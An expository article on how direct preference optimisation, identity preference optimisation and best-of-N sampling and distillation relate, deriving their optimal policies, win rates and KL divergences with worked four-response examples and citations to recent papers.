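# Best-of-N distillation and direct preference optimisation: how the two ways of training on preferences are related

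## Preference data, rewards and best-of-N sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and best-of-N distillation are two methods of training a language model on judgements about which of its responses are better. DPO adjusts the model's probabilities directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Best-of-N distillation draws N responses, has a judge rank them and keeps the top one, then trains the model to produce such responses in a single draw. Developers apply methods like these late in training a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The two methods are closely related, although their formulas look quite different, and how closely depends mostly on what one assumes about the preferences.

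### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A program builds the response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Individual tokens matter little here, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, treat a language model as any map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. They also call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability of response y given prompt x is usually written π(y | x), and writers often drop the x because nearly all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt.

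The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stands before preference training. The samples come from it, and it is also the point from which one measures how far training has moved the model. The standard measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over responses y drawn from π

The KL divergence of π from the reference model is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference model seldom gives.

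### How researchers collect preferences

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say that comparisons are widely used because they are often easier to get than trustworthy grades on a scale. The early projects hired people to make the comparisons. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers from the company Scale AI chose among continuations of a text. This was difficult even for the researchers, who agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four, compared with 25% for guessing. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), evaluators chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. After careful training, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

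OpenAI then used the method on general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

A different labeller might have reversed roughly one label in four. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and the labels alone do not distinguish the two. Many pipelines now replace the labeller with a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or another language model. A reward model that gives each response one fixed score always ranks the same two responses the same way, so its labels do not contain this noise, though they may have other faults.

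### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce comparisons. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r and sets

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives nearly 1. For example, a prompt might have only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, each with probability 0.25 under the reference model, and with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under Bradley-Terry, D beats C with probability 0.73, B with probability 0.88 and A with probability 0.95.

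Learning a reward from preference labels means finding the function r that makes those labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). DPO minimises a loss of the same form, but replaces r with an expression built from the policy's own probabilities.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain when the logistic function is the right choice. Suppose every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each response before choosing whichever then looks better. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, whereas a normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model. Nothing about human judgement singles out the logistic version, and Sun and colleagues attribute its popularity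 to mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit.

They also point out that the data are sparser than in the model's original use, which was ranking competitors who play each other repeatedly. Public chatbot arenas are close to that original use. One ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, a response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. The reward model therefore has to predict scores from features of the text and cannot simply tally wins.

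*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that people routinely fit the Bradley-Terry model to preference data that may not have the structure it assumes. If a population mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce those preferences, but the fitting procedure will still return rewards.

### What the labels leave open

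Even when Bradley-Terry holds and data are unlimited, the reward is not fully determined, because only differences in reward enter the formula. Changing the four responses' rewards to 10, 11, 12 and 13 leaves every probability the same. The constant added may also differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward as identifiable only up to such a prompt-dependent shift. In practice, people fix the constant by convention. For example, the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

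Data that contain only a ranking leave the rewards far less certain. Suppose the judge never errs, so that D beats C every time and beats A every time. Then rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 30 fit the labels as well as 0, 1, 2 and 3 do, and so does any other increasing transformation. Cleaner labels therefore carry less information about the size of the gaps, because Bradley-Terry infers a gap from how often the weaker response wins. A response that wins 95% of the time is further ahead than one that wins 73% of the time, but a response that always wins is ahead by an unknown amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same contrast for sequential decisions, where some transformations of the reward preserve a noiseless ordering but change noisy comparisons.

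Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to choose the best of several responses only has to put them in the right order, so its exact values don't matter for this purpose. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a true numerical reward exists when only comparisons are ever observed. Their doubt seems fair, but it counts against any method whose result depends on the numerical values, including the standard training objective.

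### Reward minus a penalty for change

That objective, for a given prompt, is to find the policy π that maximises

(expected reward of a response drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β allows more change. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from the reference model may get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps responses diverse, whereas maximising the reward alone would lead the policy to give a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

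The four responses show the trade. The reference model has an expected reward of 1.5 and pays no penalty. A policy that always answers D has an expected reward of 3, but its KL divergence is log 4, about 1.39. With β = 1 it scores 1.61 and beats the reference model. With β = 2 it scores only 0.23 and loses badly. (Neither is the best available policy; a compromise does better than both.)

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes the objective by that constant and does not change the best policy. Bradley-Terry preferences determine rewards only up to such a constant, so the remaining ambiguity does not affect the solution. A noiseless judge's preferences leave more ambiguity because they depend only on the order of the rewards, while the solution also depends on their sizes. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving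 β. Raising D's reward from 3 to 30 would not change a noiseless judge's choices, but it makes the objective favour D far more heavily.

### Best-of-N and worst-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling gets better responses from a model without training it. The method draws N responses to the prompt independently from the reference model, has the judge rank them, and returns the top one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) stresses that this requires only samples and a score. It works even when the model's weights are inaccessible. Only the judge's ranking determines which response is returned, so any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the outcome unchanged.

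Worst-of-N sampling is the same procedure, except that it returns the bottom-ranked response. It is useful for making training data, because the top and bottom of the same N draws can serve as the preferred and rejected responses in a best-and-worst pair. If the draws from the four-response model are B, D and B, the pair is D over B. With N = 2, both draws are used, and Pukdee and colleagues note that this case is the ordinary pairwise comparison. They discard a pair when the two responses are identical. In the four-response example, that happens for one pair of draws in four, but two long responses from a real model will rarely be identical.

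Best-of-N sampling needs N generations and N scorings for every answer at inference, the stage at which the model answers users. The computation therefore grows linearly with N, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *BOND*. A service that handles a thousand prompts with N = 16 generates sixteen thousand responses and discards fifteen thousand. Generating the responses in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that throughput still drops by a factor of N.

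Distillation moves that computation into training. It aims to produce a new policy whose single samples follow the same distribution as the winners of best-of-N sampling from the reference model. The simplest method is to collect many winners and train the model to imitate them. A perfectly distilled policy would match best-of-N while generating one answer instead of N, and it would need no judge at inference. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation makes a model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the model it started from; improving further requires either more rounds or keeping best-of-N at inference and training the model for it.

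### Quantiles and win rates

If only the ranking is reliable, we need a measure that depends only on the ranking. One such measure is a response's quantile u, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference model's responses. Nobody can compute u exactly for a real model, but it is simple to estimate. Sessa and colleagues draw additional responses from the reference model and count how many score no higher. In their summarisation experiments, they used 16 per prompt during training.

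The phrase "no higher" counts the response itself. Pukdee and colleagues also define a strict quantile, the share that scores strictly lower. Without ties in reward, the two differ by exactly the response's own probability, which is negligible for a long text and large in the four-response example:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Quantile u | Strict quantile | Win rate against the reference model, a tie counting half |
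|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.25 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The win rate of a policy is the probability that the judge prefers a response drawn from it to one drawn from the reference model. Sriraman and Block count a tie as half a win, whereas Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, count it as a full win. Under their definition, the win rate is the average quantile of the policy's responses. The choice makes little difference when there are many distinct responses, but with four equally likely responses, the reference model's win rate against itself is 0.5 if ties count as half and 0.625 if they count in full. Counting ties as half is more natural for the small example.

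Both definitions assume a judge who always prefers the higher reward. With noisy Bradley-Terry preferences, D would sometimes lose to C or even A, and its win rate would be 0.77 instead of 0.875.

Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate to expected reward because changing the reward scale can change which policy has the higher expected reward. For example, one policy always answers B, and another picks A or D with equal probability. On the original rewards, the first policy has an expected reward of 1 and the second has 1.5. If the rewards become 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, which keeps the order, the first policy still has 1 but the second drops to 0.6. On both scales, the first policy's win rate is 0.375 and the second's is 0.5.

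### Two ways of setting the weights

Gui and colleagues observe that best-of-N sampling produces a distribution of the same form as the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, which is also the policy DPO aims for. Both can be written as a tilt of the reference model, which multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that never falls as the reward rises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Under the KL-regularised objective, the weights depend on β and on the size of the rewards, which a ranking does not provide, while in best-of-N sampling they depend on N and on each response's rank. Even with the same reference model and the same preferences, whether the two methods give every response the same weight therefore depends on the rewards, β and N.

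## How direct preference optimisation gets a reward out of a policy

Developers long optimised the KL-regularised objective in two stages, together known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to improve the policy against it. The second stage is laborious because the policy has to keep generating new responses for the reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this stage by rearranging the objective's exact solution into a formula that gives a reward for any policy. They can then use the formula to train the policy directly on the comparisons.

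### The best policy for a known reward

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it sums to some number Z (the partition function) and not to one. Dividing by Z turns it into one:

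π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π\*, the whole objective is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy and its score is β log Z.

This policy is the exponential tilt of the reference model. Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72. In the four-response example with β = 1, the weights exp(r) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and Z is their average, 7.80. The best policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Its expected reward is 2.49 and its KL divergence is 0.44, so it scores 2.05. Always answering D scores 1.61, and the reference model scores 1.5. With β = 2, D's probability falls to 0.46.

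The formula is hard to use directly with a real language model because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The first term is the implicit reward. It compares how likely a response is under the trained policy with how likely it was under the reference model. In the example, the best policy's implicit rewards for A, B, C and D are −2.05, −1.05, −0.05 and 0.95. Adding log Z, which is 2.05, to each one gives the original rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the gaps between responses are correct even without it.

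The formula applies to any policy, including one that was not trained on a reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, and the formula recovers the reward from that policy up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot detect this constant, so writing the reward as a log-ratio of probabilities does not exclude any reward that comparisons could have revealed.

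### The loss

Both responses to a prompt have the same β log Z, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving

P(y beats y′) = σ( β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β log( π\*(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) )

Everything on the right is easy to compute. DPO puts the policy under training, π, in place of π\* and fits it to the labels as one would fit a reward model. Its loss is the average over the training pairs of

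−log σ( β log( π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) )

This is an ordinary classification loss. It uses the difference in implicit reward between two responses to predict which one the judge preferred. Each pair needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. Training requires no separate reward model and no new samples.

For example, suppose training has doubled the preferred response's probability and halved the rejected one's. The ratio between them has grown by a factor of 4, and log 4 is 1.39. With β = 1, the predicted chance that the judge picks the preferred response is 0.80. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, it is 0.53, so the policy has to change much more to reach 0.80.

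In the standard procedure, the reference model generates the responses in each pair. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, and may not have the model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

### What each training step does

Gradient descent on this loss moves the policy's parameters in the direction

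β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred) ) · [ ∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the size of the step, which depends on how wrong the current policy is about the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero and σ gives 0.5. Once the preferred response is ahead by 3, the factor falls to 0.05, while for a pair that the policy orders wrongly by the same margin it is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

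Training settles when opposing labels balance. Suppose D beats C 73% of the time and its implicit reward is ahead by 1. Each label for D then widens the gap with strength 0.27, and each label for C narrows it with strength 0.73. Frequency times strength is the same for both, so the gap stays at 1. If every label favoured D, the gap would keep growing.

Both the loss and the gradient compare the policy with the reference model, so DPO can classify a pair correctly while the policy still favours the rejected response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response probability 0.001 and the rejected one 0.010, and training changes these to 0.002 and 0.005. DPO counts the pair as correct, but the model is still two and a half times as likely to give the rejected response.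 A pair can also count as correct when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

### What the derivation assumes

Z cancels by algebra alone, but the claim that minimising the loss produces π\* assumes that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the training pairs connect the responses that matter, and that the model can represent π\*.

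Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each preference, log(p/(1 − p)), is the difference between two rewards. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first must therefore add up to zero. Cyclic preferences break this rule, but Wills and colleagues point out that preferences with a consistent order can too. Suppose D beats C, C beats B and D beats B, each 73% of the time. The log-odds of the first two are 1 each, so Bradley-Terry requires D to beat B 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%, which is wrong for all three. A bigger network cannot correct this, because no assignment of rewards fits the data better.

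Two-stage RLHF shares this error. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, provided that some finite reward fits the preferences best. That policy is the reference policy exponentially tilted by the best-fitting reward, so a failure of Bradley-Terry affects both methods equally.

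Missing comparisons can leave the policy partly undetermined. If the data only compare C with D, the loss at β = 1 fixes only the ratio π(D)/π(C), at 2.72. A policy with D at 0.64 and C at 0.24 minimises the loss, and so does one with D at 0.073 and C at 0.027 that splits the remaining 0.90 between A and B. The data don't need to contain every pair, though. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing A with B, B with C and C with D would be enough, because the reward gaps add up.

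The derivation assumes that the probability of every response to every prompt can be chosen freely, but a language model computes them all from shared parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, of the rewards the model can express, DPO then finds the one closest to the true reward. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The paper gives an example with three equally likely responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ that sets their weights to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the weight of the first response lowers the weight of the second.

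Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. DPO correctly learns that the first is better, and with β = 1 it sets θ to about 1. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response has lost most of its probability, and the expected reward has dropped from 1 to about 0.85. This happens even with unlimited data and perfect Bradley-Terry labels. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward would not lower the expected reward, because it evaluates all the responses the policy gives and could leave θ at zero. The two methods give different results here, although a one-parameter model exaggerates the effect.

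### When one response always wins

The result of Azar and colleagues requires a finite best-fitting reward, which does not exist when the judge never errs. If D beats C every time, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between them widens. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0, 0.007 when it is 5 and 0.00005 when it is 10. It never reaches a minimum, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

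The reward gap between D and C equals β times the change in log( π(D)/π(C) ) from the reference policy, so if the gap is infinite, C's probability must be zero, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic and has no effect in the limit. In the four-response example with a noiseless judge, DPO's limit is a policy that always answers D. The KL-penalised objective from which DPO is derived would give D a probability of 0.64 with the true rewards and β = 1.

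The problem remains when judges are noisy, because a small dataset can still look noiseless. A response that wins 80% of comparisons on average will win three out of three about half the time. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, every observed win frequency is 0 or 1. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses data in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely. The probability of every rejected response then goes to zero for any β, and a larger β only slows the decline. The preferred responses only need to keep some probability, so some optimal policies mostly give responses that are not in the data.

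Fisch and colleagues add that such data are realistic, since a model may have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. Gopalan and colleagues, by contrast, worry that the model has too few parameters. Both can be right, because a large model can fit every training pair perfectly and still have far too few parameters to set the probability of every possible response separately.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small simulations. With three responses, each pair compared once and the results consistent with a single order, DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked response at every β they tried. In a larger test, they drew 1,000 random comparisons among 1,000 responses between which the judge had no preference. The correct policy was the uniform reference model, but DPO concentrated probability on a few responses that had happened to win and pushed some that had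 happened to lose down to probabilities around e^(−57). These simulations trained simple tables of probabilities to convergence. Developers of language models can stop much earlier, but the resulting policy then depends on when they stop and is not the one β was supposed to determine.

Two-stage RLHF suffers less from this, according to Azar and colleagues, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. Fisch and colleagues get the same protection without reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model, then train the policy to minimise the squared difference between its implicit reward gap and the reward model's gap for each pair. Finite scores give finite ratios, but the method requires training a reward model, which DPO had made unnecessary.

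### A family of objectives

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. They define a family of objectives that uses preference probabilities directly, with no reward. Each member maximises

(average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) )) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the training pairs, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The argument that produced the exponential tilt applies again, with the average of Ψ in place of the reward:

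π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( (average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) over y′ from μ) / β )

DPO corresponds to the log-odds function, Ψ(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ). If Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the result is the tilt that DPO aims for. If Bradley-Terry fails, the correspondence need not hold, because averaging the log-odds may not give the best-fitting rewards.

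The log-odds function is very steep near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and raising it to 100% makes the log-odds infinite. The second improvement therefore counts over five times as much as the first, though few people would care about it that much more.

### Identity preference optimisation

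The simplest bounded alternative is Ψ(p) = p, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its optimum tilts the reference model by the probability of winning:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats a response from μ) / β )

A probability of winning lies between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/β). If the judge is noiseless, the size of the rewards also has no effect.

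Like DPO, IPO can learn directly from pairs. Let h be the amount by which training has changed the log-ratio of the two responses:

h = log( π(preferred)/π(rejected) ) − log( π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected) )

The IPO loss is the average of ( h − 1/(2β) )², so h has a finite target, and overshooting it raises the loss. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), this quadratic form keeps the log-ratios close to those of the reference model, whereas minimising DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not.

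A single target for all pairs can produce a different weight for every response, because the same responses are compared repeatedly and minimising the squared error averages their targets. Take two equally likely responses, with μ equal to the reference model. If the first always wins, every label has the target 1/(2β), and the first response ends with probability σ(0.5/β). If it wins only 80% of the time, the other 20% of labels have the target −1/(2β), and the squared error is smallest at h = 0.3/β. The formula for the optimum gives the same value. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the first response wins 65% of the time and the second 35%, a difference of 0.3, which is then divided by β.

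The optima for the four-response example at β = 1, with all pairs drawn from the reference model, are:

| Method and judge | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Bradley-Terry judge | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| DPO, noiseless judge (limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IPO, Bradley-Terry judge | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| IPO, noiseless judge | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Removing the judge's noise barely changes IPO's policy, but makes DPO concentrate its probability on one answer. β applies to probabilities in IPO and to rewards in DPO, so IPO's smaller changes at β = 1 are not in themselves a weakness. At β = 0.1, IPO with the noiseless judge gives D a probability of 0.92.

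The averaging requires responses that appear in several comparisons. When each response appears in only one pair, a flexible model can meet the target exactly for every pair. At β = 0.1, it then shifts the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of e^5, about 148, whether the preferred response was slightly or far better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for this uniform margin, which strengthens the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on lopsided ones. Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference model's, but not the probability of either one.

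IPO's target also depends on where the pairs come from, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasises. Under Bradley-Terry, changing μ only changes a constant that DPO's optimum ignores, provided the pairs still connect all the responses, whereas in IPO it changes each response's probability of winning. If the pairs came from a stronger model that seldom wrote A or B, both would lose almost every comparison under a noiseless judge, and IPO would multiply their probabilities by nearly the same factor even though B is better.

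## The distribution that best-of-N sampling produces

Best-of-N sampling has no loss function or β, but a short derivation gives the probability that it returns each response. This distribution is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective for a particular reward, so it can be compared with the targets of DPO and IPO.

### The probability of each response

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that the judge always ranks them correctly. Best-of-N sampling then returns y when every draw scores no higher than y and at least one draw is y itself. Write F(y) for the quantile of y and F⁻(y) for its strict quantile. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N. From this we subtract the probability that all N score strictly lower, because y is then not among them:

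π_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for any finite set of responses. Take response C from the four-response example, with N = 2. Both draws come from A, B and C with probability 9/16, and from A and B alone with probability 4/16, which leaves 5/16 for C. The full distributions are:

| Response | Reference model | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
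|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1/16 (0.06) | 1/256 (0.004) |
| B | 0.25 | 3/16 (0.19) | 15/256 (0.06) |
| C | 0.25 | 5/16 (0.31) | 65/256 (0.25) |
| D | 0.25 | 7/16 (0.44) | 175/256 (0.68) |

C's probability rises at N = 2, returns to near its original value at N = 4, and shifts almost entirely to D as N grows further.

Sessa and colleagues write the same probability as a reweighting of the reference model:

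π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(N−1) · [ 1 + F⁻/F + (F⁻/F)² + … + (F⁻/F)^(N−1) ]

Each term in the bracket corresponds to one position at which y can first appear among the draws. If y first appears in the third draw, the two earlier draws must score strictly lower than y, and the later ones must score no higher. The bracket accounts for the chance of drawing y more than once, and it always lies between 1 and N. For D with N = 2, the bracket is 1.75, so the formula again gives 0.25 × 1 × 1.75 = 7/16.

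### When every response is rare

A long text from a real model has a tiny probability, so F and F⁻ are almost equal, every term in the bracket is close to 1, and the bracket is close to N. This leaves

π_BoN(y) ≈ N · u^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

Another way to get this formula is to line up all the responses from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing a response from the reference model is then the same as picking a uniform random number and taking the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N such numbers and keeps the largest. The largest is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N, so its density is the derivative, N·u^(N−1). *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses this argument to write the average reward of best-of-N as an average over reward quantiles, weighted by this density.

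The continuous formula is exact only in the limit where the number of responses goes to infinity and the probability of each goes to zero. For the four responses with N = 2, it gives probabilities of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1. For responses with probabilities around one in a million, the error is negligible unless N is enormous or the response is among the very worst.

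Both formulas also make sense when N is not a whole number. Sampling requires a whole number of responses, but Beirami and colleagues note that methods for distilling best-of-N use the extension to non-integer N.

### The reward that best-of-N maximises

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The weight u^(N−1) already has this form, because it equals exp( (N−1) · log u ). Best-of-N sampling is therefore the optimal policy for

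r(y) = log u, with β = 1/(N − 1)

Rescaling divides by the average of u^(N−1) over the reference model's responses, which is 1/N, and this gives the factor of N in front.

Sessa and colleagues derive the exact version for a finite set of responses. Its reward includes a correction for repeated draws, equal to the logarithm of the bracket, divided by N − 1. The correction lies between 0 and log N/(N − 1), and this upper limit falls from 0.69 at N = 2 to 0.05 at N = 100. In the small example, the log-quantile reward with β = 1 and no correction gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while best-of-2 gives 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. With real text, Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made little difference and left it out of training.

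Amini and colleagues come to nearly the same reward by asking what objective best-of-N optimises. One answer is trivial: it is the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution. To get something more useful, they bound that divergence. The probability π_BoN(y) is at least N · F⁻(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y), the chance that exactly one draw is y and the others score lower. Substituting this and dropping the factor N gives, for any policy π,

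−KL(π ‖ π_BoN) ≥ (N − 1) · (average of log F⁻(y) over y from π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Dividing the right-hand side by N − 1 again gives the KL-regularised objective with β = 1/(N − 1), except that the strict quantile replaces the ordinary one. The worst response has a strict quantile of zero, so its reward is minus infinity. A policy that maximises the bound would therefore never give A, while best-of-2 gives it one time in sixteen. In a test on generating positive film reviews, models trained on the bound performed about as well as models trained on the full objective.

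N therefore plays the same role as β in the usual objective. At N = 1, β is infinite and the policy stays at the reference model. N = 2 corresponds to β = 1, N = 11 to β = 0.1 and N = 101 to β = 0.01. As N goes to infinity, β goes to zero and the policy gives only the top response. These values of β apply to a reward measured in log-quantiles, so they aren't directly comparable with a β chosen for another reward scale.

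### How the weights treat good and bad responses

Because log u depends only on rank, best-of-4 would still return D 68% of the time if D's reward were 30 instead of 3. With that higher reward, sampling from the exponential tilt of the raw reward with β = 1 would return D almost always.

Best-of-N sampling also cannot raise any response's probability more than N-fold. It can return y only if y is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N · π_ref(y). The same limit applies to any group of responses, so if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, best-of-16 solves it at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect judge. An exponential tilt of the raw reward has no such limit, and a large enough reward can make a one-in-a-million response nearly certain.

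Best-of-N sampling can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, but it can lower it by any factor. With N = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median response becomes 2,048 times less likely. Only responses above the quantile N^(−1/(N−1)) become more likely. This threshold is 0.5 for N = 2, 0.83 for N = 16 and 0.95 for N = 100.

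The lopsidedness comes from the logarithm. Moving from the median to the top raises log u by 0.69, while moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises it by 3.9. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the reward pushes a policy to avoid bad responses more than to seek excellent ones, and they conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), a larger N only moves the winner closer to the top of the judge's ranking. This suggests some caution, because an imperfect judge then has to be right about those top responses.

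### Win rate

In the continuous case, a response's win rate against the reference model is its quantile u. The win rate of best-of-N is the average of u under the density N·u^(N−1):

∫ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N + 1)

Beirami and colleagues give a simpler reason. If we draw N + 1 responses from the reference model, give N of them to best-of-N and use the last as the opponent, each response is equally likely to be the best. The opponent's response is therefore the best with probability 1/(N + 1).

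The win rate is thus 67% for N = 2, 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. Going from 16 draws to 100 adds only five percentage points.

With a finite set of responses, identical draws produce ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is at most N/(N + 1). In the four-response example, it is 0.656 instead of 0.667 for N = 2, and 0.779 instead of 0.8 for N = 4. Even a model that always answers D wins only 87.5% of the time, because the reference model answers D a quarter of the time. Gui and colleagues show that N/(N + 1) lies between the win rate with ties counted as losses and the win rate with ties counted as wins. For N = 2 in the example, these are 0.53 and 0.78. The gap narrows as each response becomes less likely.

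### KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average of log( N·u^(N−1) ) under the same density. The average of log u there is −1/N, so

KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = log N − (N − 1)/N

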